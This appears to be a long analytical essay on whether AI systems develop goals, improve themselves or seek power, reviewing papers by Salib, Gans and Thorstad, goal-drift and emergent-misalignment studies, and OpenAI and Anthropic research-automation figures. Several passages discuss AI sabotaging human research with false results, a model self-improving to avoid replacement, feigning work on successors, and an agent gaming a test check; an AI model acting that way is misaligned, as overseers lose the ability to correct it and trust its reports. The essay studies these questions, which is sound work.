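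They present this only as a toy model. Training proceeds in small steps, so it might never produce a working search procedure if a partial one performs badly. They also assume, without showing it, that a model that searches will have a coherent objective.

AlphaZero shows that search isn't enough for general agency. Its designers built a tree search into it, so it is an optimizer, but it searches only through chess moves. Learned search would give a model a productive desire only if the model searched through actions in the wider world to achieve an objective that applies there.

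Looking inside a model for a search procedure is hard. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an attempt with a language-model agent that had to reach a goal on a grid. The researchers used probes, small programs that try to read information out of a model's internal activity, and found a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, along with plans several steps long. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with both. This is some evidence that language models represent plans. But the experimenters set the goal, and a plan inside a model doesn't by itself show that the model found the plan by searching. According to the same paper, researchers have no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

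### When the best answer is an agent

A system might have no goals and still give people instructions for building something that does. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on LessWrong, makes this argument about "tool" AI, which only suggests plans for people to carry out. Suppose someone asks such a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have. The tool itself may be the most powerful of those resources, so for almost any goal, the best plan might be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. A less obvious way to do this would be to have people consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends.

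One commenter on the post objects that a tool given a limited task and told to stop would do just that, as Google Maps doesn't send you to Timbuktu when you ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells. The reply is that stopping after suggesting a plan doesn't limit what the plan contains. That seems right, but the worry applies only to tools that search a very wide space of plans. Google Maps searches only for routes, none of which would turn it into an agent.

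*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* applies the idea in a story about a language model that has no wants or memory and can't think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. A user asks how to get a lot of paper clips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two websites. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all of the code.

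The program is a crude agent, since it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it. The model wrote it because programs like this can be effective, and it had learned to give effective answers. In the rest of the story, the program's copies multiply, record their results in a shared database and start to coordinate. Nobody trained the model to pursue this result, and it never acquires that goal. Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help, because it then suggests getting a different model and asking that one for the code.

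The story doesn't rely on premise 3, because the agent's goal comes from the user's question rather than from the model's desires. Nothing bad happens in the story because the user reads the program and decides not to run it. The argument is strongest when nobody reads the code first, which is often the case with a coding model that can run its own programs. A goal that starts this way would also last only as long as the program kept running, so it is a poor example of a system having goals of its own, though it could do just as much harm.

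### Whether training has to select for agency

Greater intelligence also may not automatically produce goal-directed behaviour. To act on large goals, a system has to understand that it is part of the world, consider long plans, choose between them by their results, care about effects that are far away or far in the future, keep to one plan, and adapt it when circumstances change. A system could be very strong in some of these abilities and weak in others. On this view, each ability develops only if training rewards it.

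The human visual system does very sophisticated processing but has no aims of its own. Similarly, a question-answering model might come to answer questions that no human expert can, without making long plans or caring what happens after it answers. This idea gets some support from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, have often been easy for machines, and vice versa. Wanting things comes easily to people because evolution selected their ancestors for acting in the world, but it might turn out to be harder to build into a machine than scientific reasoning.

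Whether this should reassure anyone depends on what developers train their systems to do. An agent that learns in an open-ended environment will usually do better if it plans ahead, and competition with other agents adds to the pressure to plan. Customers also have reasons to prefer a system that can work out the details of a vague assignment. If companies train for these abilities because they are useful, agency and capability will rise together, even though neither produces the other. The goals could also grow in scale. Humans evolved in small groups, but some now try to influence the whole world over centuries, and a model that learned to pursue goals in short training tasks might pursue larger ones outside them.

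On this view, better reasoning alone doesn't produce aims, as Jebari and Lundborg also hold. But they treat training as a special case of outside interference, while on this view it is the ordinary way for a machine to acquire aims.

### A model that follows any instruction

Jebari and Lundborg used AlphaZero as the main example in their 2020 paper. The coding model is a harder case. It can do tasks as different as speeding up a training program and drafting a contract. If we describe it as having a desire to do what its instructions ask, that desire directs its behaviour in an enormous range of situations, so the desire is highly productive by their definition.

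Jebari and Lundborg hold that we should attribute to a system whichever desire better predicts its behaviour. "It will try to fix the bug" is a far more useful prediction than "it will produce likely text". This counts against saying that the model only wants to produce likely or highly rated text, in the way that AlphaZero only wants to arrange pieces. Text is also a less limited medium than a chessboard, because people can write about anything, and text that is code or a command to a tool can change things outside the conversation.

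Even if a specialised system can't become general by itself, that may have little bearing on language models, which are already general. Their generality came from outside, as premise 3 requires, through training that people chose. They look rather like Iron Ore AI, whose broad desire is limited by its ability, except that the makers of language models intended the breadth.

But a model that follows instructions may resemble Castelfranchi's contractor, working on anything at all and dropping it once the instruction changes. It would then be a general agent by Jebari and Lundborg's definition, without pursuing any particular goal from one job to the next. The worry about machines with goals of their own depends mainly on whether training also gives such models aims that last when the instructions change or stop.

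### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The evidence on this is mixed, and much of it concerns goals that people assigned. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses the abilities it has. They scored goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

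In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it could measure each block any number of times with an imprecise ruler. Suppose that random towers average 15 centimetres, the model's towers average 16.5, and its measuring skill, tested separately, would allow 17. The model gained 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over random, so its score is 0.75. The score measures how much of its ability a model uses, so a weak model that uses all of its ability can score 1 and beat a strong model that uses only part.

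Most of the eight models scored below 1, which represents full use of their abilities, on at least some tasks. They often took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The two best models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close to 1. The scores were fairly consistent across tasks and differed from task performance, which supports treating goal-directedness and capability as separate properties. The scores don't show whether a model would pursue a goal that nobody had assigned.

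Assigned goals can also fade. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that every agent it tested tended to drift further from its original goal in long tasks that required it to adapt under pressure from competing goals. Its successor, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), found recent agents much steadier. When told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund, they mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when the researchers started them off with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued the drift. An agent with a firm aim of its own should have been able to return to maximising profits despite the record. These agents seem to have taken their goal partly from the behaviour in the record.

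Another approach is to look for preferences that hold across many choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes models that had to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models were more decisive and had fewer circular preferences, and a utility function described their choices more accurately. The paper presents this as evidence that value systems emerge as models grow, which would be close to what Bostrom expected.

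Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) dispute this in *Incoherent Values*. They point out that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and that a real preference should extend to new ones. They took statements from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from the least to the most attractive. The versions might run from slight relief of an illness to a complete cure. A model that chose slight relief over some fixed alternative should also choose the cure over it. After checking the versions for quality, they kept 100 sets and compared each with 30 alternatives. A set passed against an alternative if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

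| GPT-5.4 model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns, so coherence didn't rise consistently with size. It rose when the models had time to reason, which also makes models better at many tasks, so coherence may still be related to capability.

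The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in a set counts as a failure. But a model that always chose the alternative would pass, even though its choices would reveal nothing about how it valued the different versions. Ajayi and colleagues add other measures for reasons like this. Even so, a model that fails at least a quarter of these comparisons does not closely match the agent with a single utility function that Omohundro described.

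A model's mistakes are a third kind of evidence, because a hidden aim should push them in the same direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into squared bias, which is the consistent part, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. It calls the share due to variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose the coding model's target is a five-hour run. If four attempts all take seven hours, the bias is two hours and the variance is zero, so error-incoherence is 0. If they take three, seven, three and seven hours, the average is five hours and all of the error is variance, so error-incoherence is 1. The average squared error is 4 in both cases, but only the first looks like steady pursuit of a different target.

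Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on tasks including science questions, coding and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the trend was noisy and tended the other way.

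They also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer by predicting each step of a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. This is a simple version of learned optimization, with the objective known in advance. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

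Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. This counts against the idea that greater capability by itself makes models steadily pursue hidden aims. However, they measured the *share* of errors that are inconsistent, and that share can rise even as a model gets better at reaching whatever it is aiming for. The tasks also had clear correct answers and well-chosen objectives. Hägele and colleagues worry that when the training objective itself is wrong, consistent errors would make up most of the total as models improve. The red-door agent's errors would be of this kind, since it would reach the wrong object every time. The models also date from 2025, and averaging over many attempts reduced the variance, so later systems that correct their own mistakes might be more consistent.

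The most surprising evidence comes from fine-tuning, further training on a small, specialised set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, and some claimed that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

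This result bears directly on the practical side of Jebari and Lundborg's argument. They hope that people can limit general agency by giving machines narrow instructions, but here narrow training changed behaviour very broadly. Premise 4 still stands, because no narrow desire produced a broader one. The researchers' training was an outside influence, and it acted on a model that already had concepts covering most of human life. But the result should make people much less confident that narrow training will have only narrow effects on a general model.

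It is less clear that these models acquired goals. A model can claim that humans should be slaves without planning to enslave them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misbehaviour as broad but uneven across questions, whereas a single new goal might have produced more uniform results. Zhang and colleagues could also use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict its scores on particular questions afterwards, which suggests that the training may have amplified existing tendencies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on insecure code led models towards seeking control and violating privacy, while training on incorrect advice led them to give directly harmful recommendations. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

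A more informative experiment would give one of these models a long task with real tools and no mention of control or harm. If the model repeatedly worked to gain access it didn't need, and found new methods when the old ones stopped working, we would have good reason to say that narrow training had given it a productive desire. If all it did was write alarming sentences when asked for its opinions, that would be better evidence that training had changed its style of answering.

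## Whether a system with goals would improve itself

Suppose that a system does have a final goal, however it came by one. Many writers on AI risk expect it to improve itself even if nobody asks it to. The argument is short:

1. A more capable agent can achieve almost any final goal better than a less capable one.
2. An agent takes the actions that it expects will best achieve its goal.
3. So an agent that can improve itself will do so.

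If this is right, goals bring capability with them, and any machine that persistently pursued something would also become a self-improving machine.

Omohundro (2008) explains that the incentive to self-improve might be strong because a change to a system's own software lasts, so it can pay off over the system's entire future. He also warns that many modifications would be bad from the system's own perspective. Bostrom's claim is more guarded than most summaries of it. In a passage that the encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence* quotes, he says that a rational agent would place a very high value on cognitive enhancement "at least" in the special case where its final goals are "fairly unbounded" and it could become the first superintelligence.

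### What the argument assumes

Whether self-improvement is worthwhile depends on how much work there is to do, what resources the improvement takes and whether the system would keep its goal afterwards. Suppose the coding model's final goal is to speed up as many functions as it can. It can speed up ten a day, or it can first spend five days improving itself and then speed up fifteen a day.

| Working days left | Functions if it just works | Functions if it improves first |
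|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 75 |
| 15 | 150 | 150 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,425 |

With less than fifteen days left, the model should skip the improvement and work on its task. It should do the same if its goal is to speed up only forty functions, since it would finish those in four days.

Bostrom replies that even an agent with a limited goal, such as making exactly one million paper clips, can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it may keep using resources to recount. That would make nearly every goal unbounded in practice. But each recount removes less doubt than the one before, so an agent that cared even slightly about saving resources would soon stop. Some goals would also give a system a direct reason not to improve itself. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions two, using as few resources as possible and being as unintelligent as possible.

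Whether the goal survives the improvement matters most for what follows. Let p be the chance that the improved model still has the goal of writing fast functions, and assume that otherwise it does nothing for that goal. With 100 days left, improving yields an expected 1,425p functions, compared with 1,000 for staying the same, so improving is better only if p is above 0.70. More time barely lowers this threshold, since p would have to exceed two thirds even with unlimited time. A larger gain lowers it much more, and if the improved model could write a hundred functions a day, a p of 0.11 would be enough. However, a change that multiplies output by ten is presumably more likely to disturb the goal.

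Omohundro's argument that agents will protect their goals therefore conflicts with his argument that they will improve themselves, whenever an improvement puts those goals at risk.

### An AI's reasons to fear its successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024), the law professor Peter Salib turned this conflict into a case against the standard argument. Salib first posted the paper in May 2023, and LawAI reissued it in August 2026. The published version accepts the usual reasons for thinking that advanced AI threatens people, including that alignment, making a system pursue the goals its maker intends, is hard. Salib argues that an AI thinking of building a more capable AI would face the same problem and should be just as worried.

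He considers several ways a paper-clip machine might try to keep its successor loyal. It could give the successor a copy of its own objective. But if that objective credits each machine only with the clips it makes itself, the successor becomes a stronger competitor for the same metal.

The two machines could instead share one objective. Salib thinks this fails too, because the first machine may not value its official objective. For example, it might have been rewarded in training for making clips and learned to value bending metal into the shape of a clip. The successor, trained on the same objective, might find that casting clips in moulds is faster and learn to value that instead. The successor would then be a disaster by the first machine's standards, even though it would make more clips.

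Something like the first half of this story has happened in a small experiment. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in a setting where chests always outnumbered keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless.

Salib gives reasons to expect that an agent will, by default, learn a goal other than the rewarded one. Many goals correlate with the rewarded one during training, so the agent is likely to find one of the others first. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around. People, for example, decide what to do in the morning by thinking about food, not about their number of descendants. A machine that has learned such a goal can't simply copy it into a successor, because the goal is spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

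### Which ability comes first

According to Salib, whether a particular AI would refrain from self-improvement depends on three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning its successor. An AI could gain these abilities in any of six orders.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Salib's first estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves, then stops until it can align | Moderate |
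| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

The fourth and fifth ratings are hard to reconcile. In both cases, the AI can align a successor by the time it can build one, so it should behave the same way.

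Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because easier abilities should come before harder ones. To see the risk, a system only needs to be aware of its own goals and realize that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs that awareness and advanced skill in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because an aligned system is just one of the many capable systems that someone might build. He points out that ordinary filmgoers understand the risk, few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could explain the risk, including the risk that AIs pose to other AIs, when it was not yet very good at machine-learning research.

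He predicts that once AIs reach roughly human level, progress will pause for a time, "at least if AIs have their way". That would give people a chance to solve alignment before the AIs do. The pause would be less comforting if the AIs solved it first, because they would align their successors with themselves and not with people.

Salib also argues that the dangerous orders would be likely only in a world that is safe for other reasons. If alignment were easier than improving AI, people should solve it soon, since they can already improve AI. But an AI might pass on its goals more easily than people pass on theirs, perhaps because it can experiment on copies of itself. Its success would then not be a sign that people were close to solving alignment.

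The ranking also depends on a rather demanding idea of self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own harness and raised its score without any apparent awareness of its goals. Salib says in a note that people might use narrow, unaware systems to improve AI, which he calls a serious danger. He doesn't count this as self-improvement because he is answering an argument about rational agents. That is fair in a reply to Omohundro and Bostrom, but it leaves a good deal out of a forecast of whether AI progress will pause.

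Explaining a risk is also different from acting on it. GPT-4 could explain why an AI should fear its successor, just as it could explain why a medieval knight should fear dishonour. To hold back from improving itself for Salib's reasons, a system needs goals that it cares about keeping, and a good summary of the argument is not evidence that it has such goals.

### Whether AIs could hold back together

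Even if all AIs would rather not improve themselves, competition might force them to. People already face this problem. Companies and countries that worry about advanced AI keep building it because they fear that others will.

Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better. They could show one another their code, which would make promises easier to check, and an AI could predict what an exact copy of itself would do. There might also be very few of them at first. He adds that AI development may resemble a stag hunt, in which each side is willing to hold back as long as it trusts the others to do so. That is easier to resolve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the others do.

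Salib's suggestion about code is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. He argues that an AI would fear its successor because it can't read the goals of a trained system. If so, it can't read a rival's goals either, and seeing the rival's billions of parameters would not tell it much. Salib acknowledges that this could be a hard problem. Exact copies avoid it, but only while all the AIs involved are copies.

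Having many agents also makes it less likely that all of them will refuse to build a stronger successor. A commenter on KvmanThinking's LessWrong post *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* (2025) imagines a hundred agents, of which ninety-nine refuse and one builds the successor because it either doesn't care about passing on its goals or wrongly thinks that it can. If each of a hundred agents independently had a 99% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refused would be only about 37%.

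Salib considers whether AIs might also stop *people* from building stronger systems. They could corrupt research data, plant bugs, damage hardware or produce false results. He presents this as a way AIs could save humanity from its own inventions. It might, but by then people would have lost control of their research to machines that deceive them, which is one of the outcomes they feared. Such AIs would have another motive for sabotage, since companies stop running old models once they have better ones.

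That motive can also work against restraint. Suppose the coding model expects the company to replace it in ten days, and that only a stronger successor could prevent this. Staying as it is would then yield 100 functions instead of 1,000. The gamble could yield 1,425, so the model should take it even if p is as low as 0.08.

### Improvements that leave the goal alone

Salib's best examples involve training a new machine or training the old one on new data. A system can also become more capable in other ways, some of which hardly affect its goal.

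A system could run the same program on faster processors. Salib calls this relatively limited and low-risk, and has two replies. The system might have to do something as conspicuous as building a semiconductor factory, which would give people a chance to stop it. And very large gains in speed could change its priorities. A copy of a human brain running thousands of times faster than normal would find ordinary objects maddeningly slow and would solve problems differently from the original person. In the first reply, Salib underestimates how easily a system with money and internet access could rent existing processors. The second seems right for extreme speeds, but it is hard to see why running twice as fast would change a coding model's priorities.

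Building better tools is even safer. If the coding model writes a faster profiler, it might introduce a bug, but it probably won't change its final goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine got better at repairing software without the kind of retraining Salib's argument is about.

Making copies is a harder case. A copy has the same goal as the original, but if the goal is for *this* machine to bend as much metal as possible, each copy is a rival. Salib thinks goals of this kind are likely, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. He adds that large groups, such as corporations, often behave in ways that none of their members intended. The original could limit the danger by giving each copy one short task and then deleting it, if the copies accepted this.

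A cautious system could also improve itself in small steps, test each new version and restore a backup if its goal had shifted. This would work only if the tests could detect the shift and the new version didn't control the backup.

So Salib's argument is strong against training a much more capable successor but weak against buying processors or writing tools. Nobody knows how far these safer methods could take a system. If they could take it well past human level, the fear of successors would do little to slow its improvement.

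Another objection is that it may be easier to check that a successor has a simple goal, such as maximising a count of paper clips, than to check that it shares something as complicated as human values. A machine with a simple and dangerous goal might then improve itself quickly, while one that cared about people held back. The objection is strongest for designs like the Gödel machine, where the goal is an explicit function and the machine can prove things about it. It is weaker for trained networks, because a machine that learned even a simple goal in training, such as bending metal, would still have trouble finding it among its own parameters.

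### Gans's economic model

The economist Joshua Gans reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts from what economists call a jungle economy, in which the stronger can take everything from the weaker. People have strengths from 0 to 1. A paper-clip AI starts with no strength but can use resources to gain some. If it reaches strength y, it uses up c(y) in resources and takes the resources of everyone weaker.

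Suppose people's strength ranges from 0 to 1, and 2 units of resources are spread evenly across that range, so an AI of strength y can take 2y units. If reaching strength y uses y²/2 units, each increase in strength gains the AI more than it uses. The AI therefore goes all the way to 1, takes everything and has 1.5 units left. If reaching strength y uses 2y² units instead, the AI does best to stop at 0.5, which leaves it with 0.5 units. So the outcome Gans calls the paperclip apocalypse, in which one machine takes everything, happens only if gaining power uses few enough resources.

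Gans then makes two assumptions about how the AI gains strength:

- **A1:** An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals.
- **A2:** Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

Under these assumptions, the paper-clip AI never switches on the AI that specializes in gaining power. That specialist would become stronger than its maker and use every resource to gain more power, leaving nothing for paper clips. The paper-clip AI would still switch on research AIs, for example to find a way of making clips from wood, because it could withhold resources from them. In this model, an AI improves itself only in ways that don't create something stronger than itself. Gans concludes that the AI would have to get its resources by trading with people, who could not end up worse off.

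Salib calls the assumptions "highly debatable". He objects to A1 and to the further assumption that the paper-clip AI can't align the specialist, and says his own argument depends on neither. His argument does depend on alignment staying unsolved for a while, because otherwise the AI would have no reason to wait.

Gans discusses both weak points. The paper-clip AI might give the specialist the goal of collecting resources and handing them over. He answers that the specialist could never be sure that its maker no longer needed it, so it would keep itself running and keep gathering power at its maker's expense. Their interests would then conflict, but the maker might still build the specialist, because even one that wasted half of what it took and handed over the rest could leave the maker with far more resources than before.

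The other weak point is A1. If an AI can become more capable while remaining a single system committed to its original goal, the apocalypse becomes possible again. Gans says his paper can't settle whether an AI can do this, and he presents his result as a set of conditions, not as a reason for complacency.

The distinction between research and power also seems too sharp. An AI that gets better at finding faults in software gets better at both repairing programs and breaking into them, so a coding model could gain power in Gans's sense by becoming good at coding.

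### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Salib and Gans both grant that capability or power would be useful and then argue that it might cost too much. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges an earlier step. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad separates three claims that writers often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
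- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the law. An agent with several goals may turn down something useful because it conflicts with its other goals. Thorstad writes about power, but the distinction between what would be useful to an agent and what it would pursue applies just as well to self-improvement. A coding model that rewrites its profiler is pursuing self-improvement without harming anyone.

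Several mathematical results are meant to close the gap. In a simplified case of the best known, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose between two others. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six different orders. In four of them, the agent can reach the best state only by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that keeping more options open is better for most ways of shuffling the rewards. They conjecture that such agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

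Thorstad has three main objections. The theorem is about keeping options open, and "power" here means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wanted only to save whales would seek power in this sense.

Thorstad also describes how to reverse the result by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can do things like count sheep there, but it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states in our simplified case, the best of the twelve states lies there in five orders out of six. By the same reasoning, most agents would then choose to count sheep forever. One could object that a clever agent would see that all these states amount to being switched off. Thorstad has some sympathy with this objection, but it implies that counting states doesn't tell us what an agent will value.

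His last objection is that agents don't get their values by random rearrangement. Most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour robbing an old lady over helping her across the road, but this doesn't make the person likely to rob her. An agent's likely values depend on what training tends to produce, and the theorem doesn't model training.

Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), makes some of the same points and also discusses a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. The model divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources to wherever they produce the most utility. An agent that is indifferent to a region has no objection to draining it, and the result depends on that indifference. Thorstad objects that many of these models give agents little moral understanding or motivation, without any argument that real systems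 would lack them. He also finds it odd to treat agents as wise enough to defeat humanity but simple enough to be described by basic models of learning by reward.

*Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft that Thorstad attributes to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, considers an agent with randomly selected desires. It concludes that we should not think the agent more likely than not to promote its own cognitive enhancement. Thorstad reports that Gallow does find biases towards preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. If the bias towards preserving current goals is the strongest, it supports Salib, because an agent that wants to keep its goals has a reason to be careful about changing itself.

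These criticisms seem to refute the claim that mathematics alone shows that advanced AI will seek power or improve itself without limit, but they don't show that it won't. Training is not a random draw, which could make these behaviors either less or more likely. They could be more likely because companies reward systems for completing long and difficult tasks, and a system that learned to care about completing them would often find extra capability useful.

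Thorstad's more hopeful evidence is weaker. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer, and it refused to infect people with tumours to speed up its research. This shows that the model understood why the plan was wrong, but it is only slight evidence of what a much more capable system would do with real power. Thorstad also expects mislearned goals like the key collector's to become rarer as systems train on broader data. This is plausible, but the models that turned hostile after training on insecure code had already learned from very broad data.

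### Wanting to improve and having orders to

All these arguments are about what a system would do for the sake of its own goals. But a system can also improve itself because someone told it to, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

| The system's own goals | Someone orders the improvement | Nobody orders it |
|---|---|---|
| Favour improving | It improves | It improves if it gets the chance |
| Count against improving | It obeys, refuses or sabotages the work | It holds back |
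| No lasting goals | It improves | It has no reason to try |

The standard argument is about the first row and Salib's is about the second. Present systems seem closest to the third, although the evidence on whether they have lasting goals is mixed. In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter who imagined a hundred agents describes a language-model agent asked to speed up graphics-processor code. The agent works out which operations it can combine and writes tests to check that the output stays the same, but it is very unlikely to consider whether the code will help train a rival AI. Another participant doubts that systems able to improve themselves will have stable goals that would make them care about this.

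The two motives should lead to different behavior. A model that improves itself to serve its goal should do so only when enough work remains for the improvement to save more effort than it takes, and should stop if it learns that the company will throw its new tools away. A model that is following orders would spend five days improving itself for a ten-day job if the company told it to.

Salib's forecast of a pause is also weaker because developers may order AIs to improve themselves. A participant in the same discussion predicts that they will if AIs become smart enough to do it. Companies already pay for AI to help with AI research. A chart that Willison (2026) discusses shows daily spending on AI per researcher rising to roughly $600 by late August 2026.

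Salib's reasons would slow this down only if a system put its own goals ahead of its instructions. If told to write better training code for its successor, it would have to refuse, or pretend to try while doing something else. Either way, it would be choosing its own task, much as the project-switching model did. A company that noticed would probably retrain it or use a different model, so the systems left doing the work would tend to be those that didn't object.

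## When the task is AI research

An AI that does research under orders still has to make choices as part of the work. When the company asked the coding model for a faster training program, the company knew what it wanted and how to measure it. Suppose the company now asks for a successor that is better at mathematics. Nobody knows which change to the training will achieve that, so somebody has to decide what to try.

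We can divide the work into four parts:

- **Setting priorities:** deciding that the successor should get better at mathematics rather than at admitting uncertainty, and how much computing to spend on it.
- **Choosing experiments:** deciding to try harder practice problems before trying a new reward formula.
- **Carrying them out:** writing the code, starting the runs and fixing them when they crash.
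- **Judging results:** deciding whether a gain of two points is real and whether it justifies another month of work.

The parts of AI research overlap, since a researcher who judges a result to be weak has partly decided what to try next. But a company can give some parts to an AI and keep the others.

| The AI does | People do | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out | Everything else | People direct the research, and it moves faster |
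| Choosing experiments and carrying out | Priorities and judging | The route may surprise people, but they can reject the result |
| Everything except priorities | Priorities | The AI evaluates its own work, so false successes may go unnoticed |
| All four | Outside limits, if any | The AI may determine what its successors are for |

The third arrangement may be unsafe even though people still decide what the research is for. An agent that judges its own results can report progress on mathematics when it has only found a weakness in the test, and people would then set priorities based on false reports. One variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine found such a weakness in the check for invented tool calls.

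### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that by the company's own measurements OpenAI now had an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, decide which ideas and results to follow up, and have the final say on scaling, pausing or deploying a system. This is close to the first arrangement in the table.

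OpenAI also sorted the text its coding agents produced by the kind of work it was for, using a classification from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. The classification splits research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Every category grew between January and August 2026. Code was the largest in January, and help with technical problems and the monitoring of training runs grew notably afterwards. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the text.

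That fraction probably understates the agents' influence on plans. A decision to drop a project takes one sentence, whereas its code may run to thousands of lines. And if a researcher asks an agent to summarise ten experiments and then pursues the one that looks best in the summary, the agent has helped choose the next experiment, although its summary would count as analysis.

Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. By mid-August, the research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, but this ratio measures how long the agents ran, not how much they contributed.

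OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*, this system would generate research questions and conduct experiments with less human supervision. It would therefore choose at least some of its own tasks. How much it would choose depends on whether its questions are about how to reach an aim people have set or about which aim to pursue.

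### Anthropic's index

Anthropic published its own figures eleven days later. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. For the first of these it offers a prototype, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which uses another scale from Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the main levels:

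- **AL0:** AI has no part in the work.
- **AL3:** AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4:** AI "leads". It can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI works fully autonomously. It identifies a problem, determines what needs doing, develops and tests a solution and deploys it, all without a person.

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by this measure, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

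"Leads" is a confusing word for AL4 because the leader of a human research team usually has a say in which problem the team works on, while at AL4 someone gives Claude the problem in a prompt. Claude could in principle lead all of Anthropic's research in this sense without setting any of its priorities.

The step from AL4 to AL5 also combines two changes that could happen separately. The AI starts choosing the problem, and humans stop supervising it. A company might let a model choose its own problems but still check every result itself, or it might assign the model a problem and leave it unsupervised for a month. Neither case fits the scale well, and a single score would hide the difference between them.

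Anthropic is also rating itself. It built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, which people write for other purposes. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. A model that overrated other models' work would inflate the index. But a steady bias would affect both February and August, so the rise seems better supported than the exact figure of 26%. Even the rise could be partly an artefact if staff mentioned Claude more often in their messages as they got used to working with it.

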